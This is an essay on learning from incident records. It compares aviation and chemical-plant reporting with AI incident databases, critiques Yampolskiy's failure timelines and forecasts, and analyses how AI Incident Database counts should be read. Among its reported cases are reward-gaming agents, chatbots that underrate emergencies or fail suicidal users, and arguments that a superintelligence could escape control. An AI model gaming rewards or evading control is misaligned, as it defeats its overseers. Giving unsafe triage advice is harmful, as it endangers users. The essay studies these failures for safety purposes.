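# Incident databases and the prediction of advanced AI failures from past examples

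## How aviation and the process industries learn from accidents

An incident database records events in which a technology caused harm or came close to it. Designers, operators and regulators consult it to learn what has gone wrong before. Airlines and chemical plants have had such databases for decades, long enough to find out what the records can do and where they mislead. In AI, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy began publishing lists of failures in 2016, and *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced an AI Incident Database that took aviation as its model. Researchers hope that these records will keep known failures from recurring. Some also hope to use them to predict the failures of far more capable systems, which is harder.

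### Accidents, near misses, precursors and exposure

The US federal reporting rule, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR), defines an aircraft *accident* as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. It reserves *incident* for lesser events that affect or could affect safety. People who catalogue AI failures use "incident" more broadly, for any harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, however serious.

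A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *precursor* is an event that completes some of the steps leading to a severe accident. The two often coincide, but a precursor need not frighten anyone. A backup pump that fails its monthly test in a plant running normally has removed one barrier against disaster, and the only trace may be a line in a maintenance log. (US nuclear regulators go as far as calculating how likely each such event was to end in damage to the reactor core.)

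*Exposure* is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as flights or hours of operation. Dividing a count of events by exposure gives a rate. Michigan Public (2025) reported 944,179 commercial operations at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, between October 2021 and December 2024, and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters, or one for every 62 operations. In 85 cases, or about one for every 11,000 operations, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Comparing Reagan National with a busier airport, or one year with the next, requires the number of operations as well as the number of events.

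### One collision, from the crash to the remedy

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River half a mile from Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard. Federal rules require civil operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after any accident and after certain incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. Operators must also preserve the wreckage and recordings, and file a written report on an accident within ten days. Because these duties do not depend on goodwill or press interest, the American record of accidents should be nearly complete.

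The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that accidents may expose failings in the department's oversight.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress the board's full analysis of a collision between a helicopter and a jet. The helicopter's voice recorder showed that its crew missed two parts of the controller's messages. Poor reception cut out the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was turning toward a different runway. Seconds before the crash, someone aboard the helicopter pressed a microphone key and blocked the words "pass behind that". The investigators also studied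 the charts and calculated that a helicopter flying the published route at its 200-foot ceiling, along the eastern shoreline, would pass only about 75 feet below a jet descending to runway 33. The NTSB's statement of probable cause first lists the placement of that route by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control.

Investigators turn findings like these into recommendations. The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but it issued no instruction to climb or descend because it suppresses such instructions below 900 feet. When investigators simulated the encounter with a newer system and a 300-foot limit, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study a lower limit and, if it proves safe, to require airlines to refit their aircraft. Another simulation tested ADS-B In, equipment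 that receives position broadcasts from nearby aircraft. It would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, while the warning they received came about 20 seconds before. The board asked the FAA to require the equipment. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

The board can only recommend fixes. The FAA decides whether to impose them on airlines or airspace, and its record is mixed. On March 11, 2025, the board issued an urgent recommendation to keep helicopters off the route while jets were using the runway, and three days later the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing that stretch. The board had also called for ADS-B In on sightseeing flights after a 2019 collision in Alaska, but in November 2024, two months before the Potomac crash, the FAA declined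 to add requirements. It had still not agreed to a mandate in September 2026, when the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The board counts 82% of all its closed recommendations as implemented, but that figure excludes those still open.

The hazard had also been on record for years. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route, but their superiors did not act. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers, who mostly checked compliance with rules, classified none of them as a near midair collision. "The data was there," Transportation Secretary Sean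 Duffy said in WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025), but nobody had analysed it well enough to see the risk.

### Why people who report near misses get protection

Unlike a crash, a near miss can stay hidden, because it leaves no wreckage and often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to these two events.

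The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and NASA runs it. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a reporting scheme run by the agency that punishes them. A pilot who files a report within ten days of a violation avoids a fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and merge accounts of the same event into one record. Staff remove the names, return the identifying slip to the reporter and destroy the original report. If a report points to a current hazard, they alert whoever can correct it, since ASRS has no power to do so itself.

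ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, compared with about 400 in its early days, although flying has not become 25 times more dangerous. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and recovered to 106,087 by 2023. The number of voluntary reports changes with the amount of flying and people's willingness to report, so ASRS is good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common they are. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

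### How much of the improvement came from the records

*Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres, 2024) estimates that a passenger boarding a flight somewhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022, roughly a 39-fold fall. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall since 1970 in deaths per passenger-mile. The per-flight figure is the better guide because most fatal accidents happen around takeoff and landing. Flights have become longer, which adds miles without adding much danger, so the per-mile figure overstates the improvement.

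Nobody can say precisely how much of aviation's safety gains came from recorded incidents. NASA concedes that it cannot know how many accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented. ASRS reports did contribute to specific changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against idle conversation during critical phases of flight, and to early work on collision-avoidance systems. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US agencies and companies that worked through accident records from the late 1990s, ranked the causes and agreed on fixes. The team credits this work with helping to cut US fatality risk by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but there was no comparison group, and airlines were also renewing their fleets over those years.

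Better engines, flight simulators, weather radar and satellite navigation also made flying safer. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the accident records, because accidents often prompted the engineering. For example, the FAA made airlines install the ground-proximity alarm, which sounds when an aircraft gets too close to terrain, after Flight 514 hit the mountain.

### Chemical plants and refineries

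Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical plants and refineries. The European Union's accident database, eMARS, originated in a 1982 directive that followed the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy. The current version of the directive requires member states to report any accident above certain thresholds, which include a death, six people on site hospitalized for at least a day, or €2 million of damage on site. It also calls for reports of near misses of particular technical interest. After four decades, the database holds somewhat more than a thousand reports, and the public versions omit company names. Roughly 12,000 sites fall under the directive, so it is possible to calculate a crude accident rate per site, though this would group gas depots with refineries.

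The US Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 along the lines of the NTSB, with power to investigate and recommend but not to fine or regulate. Since 2020, companies have had to notify the board within eight hours of a release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage. The board has issued around a thousand recommendations. It investigates in depth but has covered only a small share of the accidents it hears about.

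### Heinrich's ratio and the Texas City explosion

Because disasters are rare, safety managers have long treated small accidents as warnings of large ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich reported that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many managers concluded that cutting small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. Heinrich's underlying records have not survived, so no one can check the ratio. He also stated it for accidents of the same kind, a condition that later accounts often left out.

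Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and falls a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a catastrophe, and five overfilled towers a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The slips and falls contribute 0.0003 expected catastrophes a year and the overfills 0.005. If managers eliminate every slip and fall, they remove 98% of the events but only about 6% of the catastrophic risk. The injury rate drops to almost nothing, because an overfill usually hurts nobody.

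On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. They pumped liquid into a distillation tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a vent stack that opened to the air, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 workers in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 other people. In its final report (2007), the Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on its low rate of personal injuries, which did not accurately reflect process safety. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reached the same conclusion about all five of BP's US refineries.

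At Texas City, vent stacks of this type released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004, and in most of the tower's start-ups in the five years before the accident, the liquid level or pressure ran abnormally high. Nobody was hurt in those start-ups, and managers did not investigate them. Frequent small accidents predict rare large ones only when the two share causes. The events at Texas City were precursors in this strict sense, as were the close calls over the Potomac, where the same badly placed route repeatedly brought helicopters and jets too close together. The American Petroleum Institute applied this principle in a 2010 standard that has companies count leaks and demands on safety systems separately from injuries.

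### What makes a record useful

The first requirement is known exposure. Close calls at Reagan National can be converted into a rate because the airport counts its traffic, but ASRS reports cannot. The petroleum standard's rate is leaks divided by hours worked, which is awkward because hours worked reflect the size of the workforce better than the amount of hazardous material in the pipes.

Someone also has to investigate causes. The Texas City refinery had recorded the start-ups in its own operating data. Reviewers had examined the 874 flagged events at Reagan National, but they were checking for rule violations rather than causes.

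The system must also stay similar for past events to be informative. The 2013 near collision was still a good guide in 2025 because helicopters and jets were using the same airspace in much the same way. Decades of safe flying in earlier Boeing 737s were a poor guide to the safety of the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

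Finally, someone must have the power to require changes and must use it. The FAA could have moved the Potomac helicopter route at any time after controllers first asked, but it closed the route only twelve years later, after a collision.

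## Yampolskiy's timelines of AI failures and the predictions drawn from them

When Yampolskiy, who works at the University of Louisville, began collecting AI failures, companies had no general duty to report them and nobody counted how often the systems ran. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed 16 failures between 1959 and 2016, with one line for each, and used them to forecast how later systems would fail. (The co-author, an "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, seems to be a joke.)

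Yampolskiy's list was meant to cover failures of the intelligence a system was built to show, not failures such as a broken part. He counted only the first case of each kind and left out hacking and other deliberate harm. He did not apply these rules strictly. The list includes a robot that killed a worker at a car plant in 2015, although the paper itself attributes industrial robot accidents to causes other than the machines' intelligence. That death was also not the first of its kind, since *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) cites a robot that killed an operator in 1984. The list also includes a Go program's loss of one game to a human, although game-playing programs had been losing games for decades.

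Yampolskiy (2018) presented *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. It appeared in print in the journal *Foresight* in 2019, with a timeline that had grown to several dozen entries. In 2020 he published a shorter list of 20 in the online magazine Mind Matters, titled *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. It had four more entries than the 2016 list, including a 1977 program that wrote nonsensical stories and a game-playing agent that collected rewards without finishing the course. None was later than 2016.

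The AI Incident Database started from links assembled by Yampolskiy and by Catherine Olsson, who kept a similar list, according to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*.

### The "exponential trend"

Ten of the 16 entries in the first list date from 2015 and 2016. The paper says that the timeline "has an exponential trend", but the dates do not fit one well. A total that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, but this one took 30 years to double, from three in 1983 to six in 2013, and then reached 16 in the next three years.

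The peak in listed failures also moves with the date of writing. Scott and Yampolskiy gathered their own examples in 2019 and took nearly all of them from 2016 to 2019. The 2020 list has eight failures from 2016 and none from the next three years, though AI did not stop failing after 2016.

The number of entries for a given year is roughly the number of systems in use, times the rate at which each fails, times the chance that the person compiling the list learns of a failure. If ten times as many systems are in use and each failure is five times as likely to be noticed and remembered, the number of entries per year grows 50-fold with no change in the failure rate. If the systems also become twice as reliable, it still grows 25-fold.

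Both of the other factors favoured recent years. Companies were putting AI into many more products, and Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for suggesting examples, which they would have drawn largely from recent memory. Press attention had risen too. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles and found that the share discussing AI fell after 1987, reached its low in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Yampolskiy's first list has no entries between 1983 and 2010. Fast and Horvitz counted all discussion of AI, not just failures, but when newspapers rarely write about AI, they also rarely report its failures.

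Yampolskiy's timelines include only the first case of each kind of failure, so they measure how many new kinds of failure appear. That number depends heavily on how many new kinds of product companies launch. A thousand repeats of an old failure would add nothing to the timelines, so they cannot show whether failures are becoming more frequent.

EM-DAT, an international disaster database, has a similar problem, but its keepers were more cautious. The number of recorded disasters rises steeply from the 1960s. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes the dominant trend to new technologies and reporting initiatives, and strongly recommends excluding pre-2000 data from trend analyses.

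Yampolskiy also predicted that failures would become more serious, but his list supports this prediction even less. Its most dangerous entry is arguably from 1983, when an early warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. The entries for 2016 include a fatal car crash, but also a lost Go game and video-game characters that designed unauthorised superweapons.

### From narrow failures to superintelligence

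The forecast for advanced AI is based on four claims. First, an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Second, a general AI can do everything narrow AIs do, so it will fail in the ways they do and in new ones. Third, failures will therefore become more frequent and severe in proportion to capability. Fourth, a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, may leave no chance of recovery.

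Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admit that their claim that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X may seem trivial. If every use of a system carries the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. With a one-in-a-million chance per use, a million uses give a 63% chance of failure. The same calculation applies to lifts and light bulbs. The list of past AI failures adds little support for the claim, because a system that never failed could not have appeared on it.

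The prediction that a system will "eventually" fail also depends on the chance of failure staying well above zero. If engineers learn from each year's experience and halve the chance of some failure every year, starting from 10%, the chance that it ever happens is only about 19%. Some tasks can even be done perfectly. The paper's survey of progress in AI includes computers learning to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007.

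A general system inherits the abilities of narrow systems but not necessarily their failures, since it may do the same job in a different way. In one entry from 2011, a phone assistant was told "call me an ambulance" and began addressing its user as Ambulance. A chatbot that understands English better can do everything that assistant did without making this mistake, but it can also make mistakes the assistant could not, such as giving fluent but wrong medical advice. The general system could still fail at any of the tasks the narrow systems performed. The paper also predicts that combinations of abilities will produce "super-failures". That may be right, but the list is no evidence for it because every system on it was narrow.

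The claim about frequency treats a count as if it were a rate. More capable systems attract more use, and more use produces more failures even if each use becomes safer. Aviation, for example, grew enormously while each flight became safer. Scott and Yampolskiy give a better argument for severity than the timeline does: people hand bigger tasks to more capable systems, so a failure does more harm. The failure of a system that guards a power grid can black out a country, while a joke-writing program can only produce a bad joke. This argument is plausible, but it implies that severity depends on what people choose to delegate as well as on capability.

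The claim about irrecoverable failure does not rest on the list of past failures. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker reason that defenders get another chance after an ordinary security breach, but might not get one after a superintelligence escapes control. They combine this with the maxim that every security system eventually fails. Their argument uses "fail" for both a lapse, which is nearly certain but may be minor, and a complete loss of control. It therefore needs a reason to expect that lapses in controlling a superintelligence will be total. They give one by treating its safety as all or nothing, but no past incident can test that assumption about future systems. If they are right, it would be impossible to learn from failure in the case that worries them most.

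In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy again cites the lists, along with the maxim about security systems, to argue that AI cannot be controlled. The paper changes the maxim's label from "theorem", used in the 2016 paper, to "thesis", which is more accurate because nobody had proved it.

### How the 2016 predictions turned out

Besides the general forecast, the 2016 paper contains eight specific predictions. One was that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. This had arguably already happened. In 2015, researchers described a pneumonia-risk model that rated patients with asthma as safer than others, apparently because hospitals had treated asthma patients so intensively that fewer of them died. In his 2020 essay, Yampolskiy lists this case among past failures and then repeats the prediction.

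Later medical cases are easy to find. Scott and Yampolskiy cite a 2018 report that IBM's Watson had recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that advises people how urgently they need care. Researchers presented each of 60 cases under 16 conditions, and the chatbot underrated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. In one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting, an error close to the kind Yampolskiy had in mind. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, each time with high confidence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports an alleged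 case involving a real patient.

The figure of more than half is less reliable than it sounds because, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, it comes from 64 answers to variants of just four cases. They gave the basic version of those cases to six other models. The models underrated 17% of the emergencies in the original multiple-choice format, 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a single letter. In every free-text error, the model advised seeking care the same day instead of going to an emergency department immediately. When a physician reviewed 15 disputed answers, the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the answer key's accepted range only six times.

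Another prediction was that employee screening software would be systematically biased "and thus hire low performers". In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. McGregor cites this case, and the AI Incident Database links it to Synced's *2018 in Review* (2018), a round-up of ten AI failures. The case confirms the predicted bias, but it does not follow that such software would hire low performers, because a biased tool can turn away good applicants while those it accepts still perform well.

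These predictions deserve little credit for coming true, because they gave no rates. OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. If each asked one question and the chatbot gave dangerous advice once in a million answers, it would do so 40 times a day. Even an extraordinarily safe system would therefore fulfil the prediction about AI doctors. Someone who expected medical AI to be very safe would also have expected a few misdiagnoses, so their occurrence doesn't favour either forecast.

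Yampolskiy predicted that a Mars robot would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. This is specific enough to check, but he set no deadline, so the prediction can never be proven false.

A forecast that could be proved wrong might have said that in 2026 leading chatbots would underrate more than 20% of emergencies in a particular set of cases. It would also need to specify the answer format, because on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' figures it would have been wrong for the original multiple-choice format and right for the other two.

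Recorded AI failures have increased, in line with the broader forecast. The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents by the time of *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), but that analysis warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

### Classifying failures

Scott and Yampolskiy's 2019 paper replaced the timeline with a classification of failures along four dimensions. They hoped it would help people choose a response to a failure and look for similar risks while developing new systems. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software treated the pedestrian as a false alarm, because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky.

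| Dimension | Categories | Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for individuals, corporations or communities | Physical, individual |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious | Negligent |
| Preventability | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty, or unpreventable | With some difficulty |
| Stage of introduction | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning | Testing |

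Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure *accidental* if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and *negligent* if it could have been foreseen but was not. Public records affect this classification because a company that repeats a widely known failure can hardly call it accidental. They concede that judgments of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

They also include cases the 2016 rules would have excluded, such as hacked scooters and Chinese censorship software that works as its operators intend. They call the censorship software a failure because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful. Their collection and the earlier timelines therefore use different criteria for what counts as a failure.

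The scheme describes failures without estimating how often they occur. Scott and Yampolskiy also sketch five future scenarios, from autonomous weapons to self-replicating machines, on a chart of severity and scale that they call qualitative. They conclude that AI systems doing complex human-like tasks "will have extremely unpredictable failure modes". This conclusion is in some tension with trying to predict failures from history.

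### Can anyone predict the failures of a smarter system?

Yampolskiy has also argued on theoretical grounds that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. He offers a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reprint of *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

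At most, the proof rules out predicting every decision. For example, a weak chess player cannot foresee all of a grandmaster's moves but can often foresee an obvious recapture. The proof also assumes an unaided human, since anyone with a copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running it, provided it behaves the same way each time.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that outcomes may be easier to predict than actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. He suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. By that measure, each of Deep Blue's moves could surprise an observer who expected it to win.

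The argument therefore does not rule out predicting classes of failure. Someone can predict that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients without predicting any particular action, just as an insurer can forecast next year's house fires without knowing which houses will burn. Insurers can do this because next year's houses will be much like this year's. Yampolskiy's lists give no similar reason to expect a superintelligence to resemble past systems, and his super-failures are by definition unlike anything on record.

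The maxim that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X does not distinguish incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Deep Blue's developers could predict the outcome because they knew its goal and trusted its competence. A superintelligence with the right goal should be less likely than a weaker system to fail at X. If it has learned a slightly different goal, its competence makes the outcome worse, and predicting that outcome requires knowing what it learned. The 2016 paper describes small cases of this, such as a simulated bicycle rider that circled its target because its reward was badly designed.

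Predictions about broad classes of failure are also more likely to be right than predictions about narrow ones, but they are less useful. Scott and Yampolskiy's categories of harm would cover almost anything a superintelligence might do, so a forecast of "physical harm to individuals" could be correct however unpredictable the system was, and an engineer could not learn from it what to change. Before the Potomac collision, anyone could have predicted that aircraft would sometimes come too close together near busy airports, but preventing the collision required knowing which helicopter route was badly placed.

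## How the AI Incident Database works and what its counts measure

By 2020, other people besides Yampolskiy were collecting AI failures in Google Docs and on GitHub, but McGregor found their lists hard to use. Someone worried about a particular kind of product had to page through links, and each list reflected one person's view of what had gone wrong. McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation's records and on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known software security flaw a number. The numbers let different companies and researchers refer to the same flaw and attach their own ratings to it.

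McGregor had particular users in mind, such as a product manager planning a video recommender for children. The manager could look up Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer at a social network could search for "translate" before launching automatic translation and learn that police had arrested a user after software turned "good morning" into "attack them". One well-described case is enough for either purpose, even if it is unusual. McGregor also hoped that researchers would track how the rate of incidents changes over time, which requires more than a good collection of cases.

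### From a news story to an incident record

In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added Incident 1697, based on a press release from a California district attorney. A former Costa Mesa police officer had pleaded guilty to offences that included using confidential police databases to track his mistress, her other partners and his wife. The database's title for the case identifies the tool as a licence-plate reader system from Flock Safety.

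Every record starts with a submission, usually a link to a news article. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors made 4,932, or about 40 each. Most of these contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them.

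An editor then decides whether the event belongs in the database. An allegation is enough, and the AI system can be implicated without being at fault. In the Costa Mesa case, for example, an officer abused the license plate reader, which seems to have worked correctly. Yampolskiy's 2016 rules would have excluded the case because they ruled out deliberate harm.

If the event is new, the editor opens an incident record with its own number, and later reports of the same event go into that record. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports in 2020. Grouping reports this way keeps a heavily covered event from being counted once per report, though editors sometimes put several related events under one number.

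Incident numbers follow the order in which editors add records, not the order of events. Incident 1690, added a few days before the Costa Mesa case, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used Flock license plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. It is based on a local television story from October 2022. Because one of the two cases added that week was four years old, a contributor searching for such cases seems a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in misuse.

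The last step is labelling. The database hosts several taxonomies, none of them official, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues explain that two of these taxonomies cover different aspects of an incident. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers causes. Its labels describe what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical failure led to the misbehaviour, and each is marked "known" or "potential". The taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen.

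For Incident 1697, an annotator using the first taxonomy could record the system's goal (reading number plates) but no technical failure. An annotator using CSET's taxonomy would have plenty to record, because the officer invaded several people's privacy. The case would be much more useful to a police chief deciding who should have access to the system than to an engineer looking for bugs to fix.

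Careful labelling is slow because two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports CSET harm labels for 214 incidents, a minority of the collection. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

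### What a rise from 233 to 362 means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives database totals of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, and the incident numbers can't replace one because new records may concern old events. The totals for 2024 and 2025 can still change for the same reason.

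If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per unit of use fell by 22%, because 1.55 divided by 2 is 0.78. If use grew by only 30%, the rate rose by 19%. Doubling is plausible, since ChatGPT went from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to roughly 850 million in December. But chatbot users are the wrong measure of exposure for a licence-plate reader or a self-driving car, and nobody has a measure that suits everything in the database.

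The chance that an event gets recorded also changes. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to be recorded. Someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record of it and tell others. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the events that reach each stage pass it, 1.6% of all events end up in the database. If 60% pass each stage, 4.7% do, so the count triples without any increase in danger. A shocking answer from an American chatbot passes all six stages easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where little of the press is in English may fail at the second stage, because no one realises that a model is responsible.

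One possible correction is to compare incidents with the volume of AI news. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically collects AI incidents from the world's press. According to the monitor, incidents are getting more attention but have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. This fall is only weak evidence against AI rapidly becoming more harmful, because more stories about AI share prices would also lower the proportion.

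Mengesha and colleagues ask how many conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and in 2025 involved a chatbot that encouraged a US user or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

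They then made an estimate from usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had graded its successive models' answers in such conversations. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots, which gave 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million went badly, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went badly. By this estimate, the number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds, while the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

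The falling rate depends heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of answers OpenAI graded as bad, so dividing by the number of conversations gives back that share. OpenAI graded conversations it called challenging, so 60% probably overstates how often ordinary ones went wrong. With rough allowances for error, the researchers estimate a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both rose.

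Whatever the true rate, the 12 records cover only a tiny fraction of an estimated 4 million conversations. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, and journalists could not have known about them. For harms this private, the researchers recommend surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

### Whether the incidents are getting worse

A plain count gives an offensive chatbot reply the same weight as a death. The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to correct this by having a language model read the reports in each record of the AI Incident Database and rate the harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, including physical injury and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

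There is little evidence on severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year, but it does not report this for incidents as a whole. The Initiative also finds that the share of incidents in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" class has risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. That class covers uses the Act prohibits, regardless of how much damage they did in a given case.

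Even the rise in the content category could come from changes in reporting. In 2016 a chatbot that insulted people made headlines. If editors now ignore such stories, mild cases drop out of the record and the average severity of the remaining cases goes up.

The tracker is more informative about the kinds of incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that between 2021 and 2025, the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the shares involving fraud or deliberate harm rose. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Yampolskiy's maxim about eventual failure fits these cases poorly, since a deepfake that fools its victim has worked as its user intended. However, a category's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. If the total quadruples while the share of capability failures halves, the number of capability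 failures doubles.

It is unclear how far the ratings can be trusted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but describes the supporting article as forthcoming. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says a systematic validation study is still to be completed. The ratings also cover only individual incidents, so they miss harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. A better classifier would not remove the bias in which incidents volunteers submit.

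### A forecast to 2030

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the OECD monitor to project how many incidents regulators will face. Its monthly totals, which run from January 2018 to October 2024, start at about 20, pass 500 by late 2023 and peak at 844 in early 2024. The paper extends them by exponential smoothing, which gives the most recent months the greatest weight. In the worst case, the projected total exceeds 2,500 a month by 2030. In the average case it reaches about 1,000, and in the best case strong regulation brings it down after 2025.

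Stanford HAI's chart of the same monitor peaks at 435 in January 2026. The two figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that incidents have halved or that the best case is coming true.

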